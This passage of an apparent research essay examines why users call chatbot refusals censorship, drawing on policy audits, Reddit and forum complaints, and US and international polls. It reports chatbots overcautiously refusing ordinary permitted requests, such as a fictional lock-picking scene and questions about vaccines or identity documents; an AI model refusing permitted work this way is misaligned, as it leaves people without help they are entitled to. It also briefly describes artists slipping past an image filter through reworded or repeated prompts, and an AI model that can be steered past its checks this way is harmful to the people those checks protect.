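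Users who say they can't contest a refusal are often right, and they often get no explanation either. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the policies of 14 American AI tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. The policies listed many kinds of forbidden content but gave few reasons beyond general statements about safety. Only five tools clearly described an appeal short of legal action, and most of these appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

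Gao and colleagues also studied what users of six of these tools wrote on Reddit. They searched for posts containing words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter", and analysed 130 of them along with 3,839 comments. This method can show what people complain about, but not how many users complain.

Users of five of the six tools complained about poor explanations. Some had asked the chatbot why it blocked something. One was making pencil sketches of foxes when a filter hid one of four pictures, and ChatGPT said it didn't know why. Another user warned, "If you ask, it will just make up something based on the prompt." Appeals could also be slow. One user OpenAI had banned over image requests waited five months to get the account back.

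Without explanations, users made up their own, and not all of them involved a censor. Two users described errors. One compared an image filter to a game of chance, since a harmless prompt can happen to produce a picture that breaks the rules. The other noted that the filter seemed to ban "headshot", which can mean a portrait or a shooting. But a user who could name some celebrities in a prompt, though not Elon Musk or the podcaster Joe Rogan, suspected that the developers were "letting their personal bias get in the way".

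All three had run into a filter that seemed arbitrary, but only the last saw an illegitimate motive. People are more likely to see one when a filter blocks a famous name with political associations than when it blocks a portrait. Operators could probably prevent some accusations of censorship by explaining their errors and publishing lists of blocked words, as several of the users wanted.

People who dislike one refusal can still approve of others. In the Reddit discussions, users of three of the tools were also glad that filters stopped malicious requests, and one was relieved to have been a teenager when nobody could fake pictures of adultery.

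### Groups with reason to expect it

People whose governments have restricted their health care or art may expect a chatbot to censor them even before it refuses a request. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of whom lived in states that ban abortion.

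Six participants worried about biased answers and chatbots censoring information on abortion or birth control in some states. One wondered whether ChatGPT "is not allowed to say certain things in different states". These were mostly suspicions rather than experiences. Another participant, in Ohio, where abortion is legal, said chatbots usually respond to questions about abortion by recommending a doctor because of "the legality around it". But chatbots give the same advice about many medical subjects, so the participant may have mistaken a routine precaution for a legal one.

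The audit's findings on abortion make the suspicion somewhat more plausible, though they don't show that answers differ by state. Five of the interviewees, however, found chatbots less political than doctors, blogs or friends.

Six of the nine participants in states with bans said they avoided asking chatbots about abortion because of the legal risk. They feared that the authorities would see their questions. A study of refusals would miss these people because they never ask the question.

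Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks in 2024. The filter rejected 401 of their 2,092 image prompts, or about 19%. That rate is probably higher than for most users, because many of the artists were trying to find the system's limits or break it.

One artist, who does bodywork, couldn't generate images related to it and complained that developers "put so much censorship" into the models. The same artist tried to make pictures critical of the police. The filter rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", and later accepted a prompt for a police officer as a pig. Another artist asked GPT-4 for gay erotic poetry and thought its coy attempts sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, it refused.

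The artists could call the restrictions censorship without believing that anybody at OpenAI wanted to silence queer people. One said that the restrictions "seem set up to exclude us" or would be used that way. A rule against sexual content can have a respectable aim and still restrict people more if their art is about sexuality. By a strict definition this is discriminatory moderation, because the problem is the rule's effect, not its motive. But the researchers note that American authorities tried to ban Allen Ginsberg's poetry and have more recently banned drag shows. People who know that history have good reason to be suspicious of rules about decency.

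Some participants tried to get around the filter. They repeated rejected prompts until one got through, and one participant asked for "two loaves of bread" in the style of Tom of Finland, a homoerotic cartoonist. Another guessed that the system checked the finished picture instead of the prompt, which would explain why the same prompt could fail and then succeed without a person making either decision.

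### Adults who want an adult mode

People who write fiction with chatbots often call refusals censorship. In October 2025, Ledrake complained on OpenAI's forum, in *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, that ChatGPT had begun to block violence and sexuality even in stories. Ledrake later called safety without awareness of context "just censorship with a friendly face". It would take dozens of replies to judge how typical this mood was, and everyone who joined the thread had come to complain, but the thread shows how people use the accusation.

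One reply was about a case similar to the tenant's. ChatGPT had declined to give technical details of the lock and instead continued the story with the character knocking on the door, which it described as more respectful. "Being censored because my character picks a lock is absurd," the user wrote. The user wanted a scene, not instructions, so ChatGPT seems to have misjudged the context. Another user couldn't find an older thread on the subject and suspected that OpenAI had deleted it.

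People in the thread asked for an optional mode for verified adults and clear explanations when ChatGPT blocked something, but few wanted no limits at all. One person who accused OpenAI of censoring political views did not object to rules against bomb-making guides.

OpenAI met similar anger in November 2025, when it invited Reddit users to ask questions about its new model, GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder, the session drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical, and OpenAI staff answered only a few. Many people objected to stricter filters and to the safety system that moved their conversations to other models. They said venting about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the system. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn it off.

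None of the complaints that The Decoder quotes uses the word censorship. One user accused the company of "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" and of denying service to paying customers. These complaints may differ from those in the forum thread because people lost different things. Users moved to another model still got a reply, though not from the model they had chosen, while the novelists lost part of a story. The Decoder also notes that the forum's members are mostly highly engaged and technically skilled, whereas most ChatGPT users never explore the different types of model.

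### Whom each view casts as the censor

Someone who calls a refusal censorship must have a censor in mind, and who that is probably depends on what they think a chatbot is. The table shows what each view implies. These are inferences, because none of these studies measured complainants' beliefs about chatbots.

| What the user thinks a chatbot is | What the refusal suppresses | The censor |
|---|---|---|
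| A tool | The user's own work or choice | The maker that restricted the tool |
| A mind | What the chatbot wanted to say | The company that controls it |
| An oracle | A truth | Whoever gains from hiding it, such as a company or a government |
| The company's own voice | Nothing, unless someone forced the company to refuse | A government, if there is a censor at all |

People who see a chatbot as a mind will call its refusal censorship only if they think the company silenced it. If they think it refused on principle, they won't, just as they wouldn't call a friend a censor for keeping a secret.

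People who see the chatbot as the company's voice have the least reason to call a refusal censorship. A newspaper that turns down an article isn't censoring anyone, but if a ministry ordered it to, the newspaper is helping to censor. On this view, the Chinese refusals are censorship, while the tenant's refusal is only a company declining to speak. El Touny gives a good reason not to excuse companies so easily, since some people may have access to only one chatbot through their country or employer. If that chatbot refuses, it makes little practical difference to them whether a state or a company made the decision.

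A single complaint can mix these views. One user on OpenAI's forum had built a custom version of ChatGPT that analysed politics from a libertarian perspective, and said the system now forced it to stay neutral. The user wanted chatbots that "think independently", which suggests a mind, but also said adults should be free to use them as they like, which suggests a tool. The same post accused OpenAI of "silencing thoughtful discussion, not protecting truth", which is close to the oracle view. Researchers inferring users' beliefs from the wording of complaints would have trouble classifying this one.

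People's demands may be a better clue to how they see the chatbot. The main demands in both disputes are for things like an adult mode or a switch for the safety system, which someone who sees the chatbot as a tool would want. Many users who say "censorship" may therefore be asking for a better product. But they may also be asking for what they think a company will grant, whatever they believe about the chatbot.

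### Blame when a machine decides

Censorship requires a motive, and people often doubt that machines have one. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a human, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. A manuscript of the work, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, attributes this to people's belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced.

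In an experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. But participants in another experiment were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the hiring algorithm, which suggested a motive for its decisions.

These studies are about discrimination, but if the same pattern applies to refusals, a refusal that seems automatic should make people less angry, and knowing who set the rules could make them angrier. This pattern would explain why the Reddit user who couldn't mention Musk or Rogan moved so quickly from talking about a word filter to talking about the developers' opinions. It would also fit the earlier finding that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check once they knew it came from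 Grok.

The evidence on motive is mixed, however. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. The abstract doesn't explain why this differs from the earlier result, which Bigman also worked on. People may also blame a company heavily for what its AI does, as they did in the stories about a bank hacking, where the developer had known of the danger.

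An experiment could show everyone the same refusal of a political question and vary only the explanation. Some participants would be told that an automatic filter produced it, and others that an employee wrote a rule against the subject. They would then rate the motive and say whether they would call the refusal censorship. If machines seem to them to lack motives, participants should call it censorship more often when they are told about the employee's rule. If the poster's result holds for refusals, those told about the filter should call it censorship at least as often.

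Bigman and colleagues also found that companies gained less in reputation when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when their employees did. An operator may therefore get little credit for a filter that stops a real burglar. Most users will never hear about that refusal and will judge the filter by what it does to people like the tenant.

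## What surveys say about restricting chatbots

Pollsters usually ask what chatbots should do for everyone, so respondents may be thinking of burglars who want to pick a lock as well as tenants who are locked out. Most respondents want limits, but they might still resent a limit that affected them. No pollster seems to have asked a national sample about refusals the respondents had received.

### What people want when they choose an AI service

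Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Both samples came from online panels with quotas for age and gender, plus party in the US and region in Germany. Respondents rated "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services" from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The table gives the average ratings.

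| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive values and an ideal view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Only the safety item comes close to describing policy refusals. People cared about it roughly a point more than about an AI that promotes an ideal view of society. A refusal that lectures the user combines safety with promoting a view of society, so some people may want chatbots to refuse without lecturing.

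Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked whether everybody should be free to say publicly what they believe to be true, and to express any idea, however controversial. In research on social media, people who care more about free speech often resist moderation more. Here they cared slightly more about safety measures. After adjusting for country, age, gender, education, politics and use of AI, people who scored a point higher on the seven-point free-speech scale rated safety 0.08 points higher on average.

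That is a very small difference. Moving from one end of the free-speech scale to the other would add about half a point (6 × 0.08 = 0.48), slightly less than the gap between women and men (0.51). Together, all the characteristics in the analysis explained less than 7% of the variation in safety ratings.

The link also comes entirely from Germany, where the coefficient was 0.21, compared with −0.01 in the United States. Germans who valued free speech more gave higher ratings to all four criteria, especially accuracy, which doesn't restrict anyone. Some of them may simply rate most things as important.

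Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech, and so don't protect it in the same way. The best support for this in their data is that they found no link in the United States between valuing free speech and objecting to moderation, though one would expect to find it. But the wording of the question allows another explanation, because someone can prefer a cautious chatbot for themselves and still oppose a rule that makes every chatbot cautious.

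The surveys are also old for such a fast-changing subject. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect that the differences between the two countries could shrink as people everywhere gain experience with AI.

### What Americans would not let AI do

Newer polls cover particular uses. YouGov surveyed 1,133 adult US citizens online between 8 and 10 January for *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), asking whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do each of 15 things. The table shows nine of them, with the shares of men and women who would not allow each.

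| Use | Allow | Don't allow | Men: don't allow | Women: don't allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on investments and finance | 40% | 35% | 31% | 39% |
| Personalised legal advice | 27% | 49% | 43% | 56% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 45% | 61% |
| Definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 62% | 57% | 67% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 18% | 63% | 56% | 70% |
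| Recommending how people should vote | 11% | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 9% | 80% | 73% | 86% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 7% | 81% | 76% | 86% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 6% | 84% | 79% | 89% |

Women were more restrictive than men on every use in the table, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found the same pattern, and in their US sample women rated safety 0.69 points higher than men. Democrats and Republicans were usually closer together, differing by four percentage points or less on voting advice and both kinds of image. But Democrats were stricter about weapons (89% against 80%) and diagnoses (69% against 58%).

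Older people were stricter about the more harmful uses. For instance, 95% of those aged 65 and over would not allow hate speech, compared with 78% of those aged 30 to 44. But people under 30 were the most likely to rule out financial advice, at 41%.

The poll took place while people on X were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. YouGov did not name Grok in any of the published questions, but it defined "undressed" images as ones showing people in underwear, lingerie or bikinis without nudity, which fits many of the pictures in the news. Nine in ten respondents would not allow such images of children, and 4% would. More men than women would allow them of adults (14% against 5%). In the same poll, 56% said that most big social media platforms weren't strict enough about the content people post, and 7% said they were too strict.

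YouGov repeated the list three months later, from 1 to 5 April, for *AI Usage* (2026). Each of the 1,082 adult citizens in the sample rated a random ten of the 15 uses. Opposition to undressed images of adults was 76%, down from 80% in January, and the results for every use were within five points of January's. The strong opposition therefore wasn't just a reaction to the headlines that week in January. Without answers to the same questions from before the Grok scandal, though, nobody can tell whether it made people stricter.

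The answers about medicine are harder to reconcile with people's behavior. In April, 54% again said that AI tools should not provide even general medical information, yet 30% said they had asked AI for health advice and another 22% said they would consider it. If those figures are right, at least 6% oppose AI giving medical information but have asked it for health advice or would consider doing so. That minimum is rough because each share could be off by about four points. The true overlap could be much larger, but the published totals don't show it. Some people may also have taken "medical information" to mean something more official than an answer to their own question about a rash.

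A poll question about whether AI should help burglars leaves out how a rule would affect honest users, and people answering it will think of the burglars. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to open a pin lock and ten of them are burglars. If the chatbot refuses everyone, it may stop the ten, but it also turns away 990 people with ordinary reasons for asking.

### Whether people treat AI output as speech

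If people don't regard AI output as human speech, we would expect them to tolerate less from a machine than from a person. A survey of 33 countries, which YouGov and its partners carried out in October 2024 for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that defends free expression, allows a rough test. Average support for free speech across several issues ranged from 54% to 88% by country. People also strongly supported restrictions on generative AI by governments and technology companies. Larger shares wanted no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone, for social media than for generative AI.

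*People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, by the think tank's director, reports that fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of politicians. The article was published by FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American group that campaigns for free speech.

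Reason's *Free Speech Support Is Eroding in America* reports that surveyed Americans were far more tolerant of offensive speech by people than of sensitive content generated by AI. Among Donald Trump's voters, 80% tolerated speech that offended their own religion, as did 74% of Kamala Harris's. Only 21.5% of Americans tolerated AI-generated sensitive content such as deepfakes of politicians, and 53% supported government regulation of AI-generated speech.

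Countries with more support for free speech don't seem to be more accepting of deepfakes. Venezuela is among the five countries with the most support for free speech, but Madhyamam's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index* lists Venezuela among the countries least accepting of deepfakes. Indonesia has some of the lowest support for free speech but is among the most accepting of deepfakes.

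In a survey that the Technical University of Munich published in February 2025 (TUM, 2025), 29% of Americans said that social media users should be permitted to post offensive content to criticise certain groups. In YouGov's January poll, only 6% would let AI generate "hate speech against protected groups". That phrase sounds worse than "offensive content", so the wording probably accounts for some of the gap.

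All this fits what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest, but people could have other reasons to be stricter with AI. A deepfake, unlike a rude remark, deceives people about what a politician said or did. Some respondents may also worry about how much offensive material a machine could produce. Tolerating a person's speech usually means not wanting the government to prevent it, while supporting AI-generated content sounds closer to approving of it.

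People who don't regard a chatbot's output as speech may be less inclined to see a refusal as silencing anyone. But the think tank's director argues that someone can deny that a chatbot has a right to speak and still claim a right to hear what it would have said. The director favours treating AI as a neutral tool and holding its users responsible for any harm, which is close to the tool view. The director worries that the survey shows people are comfortable with another approach, which treats some speech as harmful in itself and blocks it in advance.

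The think tank also tested six major chatbots on 268 prompts about controversial but legal subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sports. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts in 2024 and about 25% a year later. That change doesn't necessarily go against public opinion, because a person who objects to AI insulting a religion may be happy for it to explain both sides of a debate about sport.

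### Questions from campaigners

Much American polling on this subject comes from advocacy groups, which tend to ask about the danger that worries them. FIRE had the Polarization Research Lab, a collaboration between universities, survey 1,000 Americans between 20 and 27 January 2026. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 92% said it was at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when they regulate AI. The survey also found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI.

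In February 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more regulation, asked about 2,075 people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough (*AI Polling Feb 2025 AI Chatbots*, 2025). More people worried that it would not go far enough (58%) than that it would go too far (24%), and 18% were undecided. The survey also found that 87% agreed a company should be accountable if its chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves or others and harm follows.

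These results are compatible, because hardly anyone objects to protecting free speech or to holding a company responsible for encouraging harm. People's priorities become clearer when they have to choose. In a poll of 2,005 registered voters that Morning Consult ran for FIRE (2025) that May, 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content got through, and 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation. Yet FIRE also reported that 60% thought AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it.

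People agree most clearly on protecting children. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin*, 93% of Harris voters, 96% of Trump voters and 92% of adults under 35 opposed letting technology companies make chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

ARI's question about accountability is the most relevant to refusals, because companies that expect blame have a reason to make their chatbots refuse. But the question describes a chatbot that urges someone on, while a chatbot that explained a pin lock to the tenant would only be answering her. Some of the 87% might well be annoyed by the caution that their answer encourages.

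### A rule for everyone and a refusal for oneself

*Let Them Down Easy!* is unusual because the same people judged both particular refusals and refusals in general. After rating eight replies, the 480 participants answered the question "What kind of content or requests do you believe chatbots should refuse to fulfill?" They could tick any of four categories: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, privacy violations and false information. Zheng and colleagues report that tolerance varied among the categories. They don't compare each participant's answers with their ratings of the refusals, so the paper doesn't show whether people who want limits mind them less.

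The categories also sound much worse than the requests they contained. Zheng and colleagues define the false information category as requests that lead a model to generate misguided beliefs or misinformation, often so that the user can mislead others. In the experiment, it included "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the effects of inflation on everyday life. The privacy category included a question about which documents prove someone's identity. A participant could reasonably tick "privacy violations" and still be baffled when a chatbot refused to answer that question.

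The category of a request explained about 0.5% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, far less than the reply's style did. That may be partly because all the requests were mild.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Because participants voted on short general statements, a consultation like this can show which rules people endorse, but not whether they would recognise one of those rules when a chatbot refuses their own question.

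There are at least two explanations for why people want limits on chatbots but dislike refusals. One is that they want the limits for other people. Communication researchers have long studied the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself, and its connection with support for censorship. The free-speech questions that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used go back to a 1996 study of that connection. Something similar could happen with chatbots. The tenant knows that she isn't a burglar, so she may want the chatbot to refuse burglars and still think it should have helped her.

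This needn't be hypocrisy, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also judged open refusals less appropriate when the imagined motive was harmless. A person who supports a rule in a poll may be imagining one that blocks only people with harmful motives, but a chatbot usually has only the words of the request to judge motives by.

The other explanation is that general questions bring extreme cases to mind. "Instructions for making weapons" suggests a bomb, though it could also cover carving a wooden bow. Concrete questions can change people's answers on free speech too. The Future of Free Speech found high support for free speech in the abstract in most countries, but lower and more divided support for allowing statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion. So a general question may overstate support for the principle it names, whether freedom or safety.

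Pollsters could test both explanations with four versions of one question. Two would ask generally whether chatbots should refuse to explain how to open locks, either to other people or to the respondent. The other two would describe a locked-out tenant, who would be either a stranger or the respondent. If support for refusing fell mainly when the question was about the respondent, that would favour the first explanation, whereas a fall mainly when it described the tenant would favour abstraction. I expect both to matter, but the existing polls can't show how much.

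### Seeing a mind and wanting regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used nationally representative US data from 2023 to examine whether perceived risk and trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself explain support for slowing AI development or banning advanced AI. The data came from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which also covers how much mind people see in AI, but the paper did not examine whether people who see more of a mind in AI want more restrictions on it.

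The surveys found broad support for regulation. People who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, were more likely to favour both slowing and banning it. Those who trusted AI companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. People who see a chatbot as an oracle presumably trust the technology, so they may also be less inclined to support restrictions. This is a guess, since a person can trust an AI's answers without believing that it has all of them.

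The experiments with the office assistant Corion come closer to an answer because they led people to see more mind in an AI. This did not clearly change support for bans, though an invented assistant may be too remote from real policy to change opinions about it. Still, this is the best available evidence, and it suggests that how much mind people see in an AI has little to do with whether they want bans.

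Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 US adults what governments should do about AI systems with subjective experience. About two thirds (66%) agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, while 31% agreed with banning them and 41% disagreed. Most (59%) thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience. These answers are about what people would want if AI had experiences, so they don't show whether people who already believe AI has experiences want more regulation than people who don't.

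Respondents said which rights and duties an AI system should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Large majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. Support was lowest for autonomy, computing rights such as access to energy, and civil and political rights, including freedom of expression. So even people who become convinced that a chatbot has a mind may not think a company wrongs it by restricting what it says. They could still object to the restrictions on their own behalf, or feel sorry for the chatbot, as some users of GPT-4o did.

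People can support regulating AI without supporting refusals. Regulation might slow the development of new models, make companies pay for harm or require outside tests, without specifying what a chatbot should decline. It could even reduce refusals, for example by requiring companies to explain them and offer an appeal, as many people who complain of censorship want.

Distrust of AI companies could lead people both to support regulation and to resent refusals. In the AIMS data, people who trusted the companies less were more supportive of regulation. The same distrust gives them reason to suspect that a refusal protects the company instead of the public. The tenant might therefore tell a pollster that AI needs stricter rules and still resent a rule that a company has written for itself.
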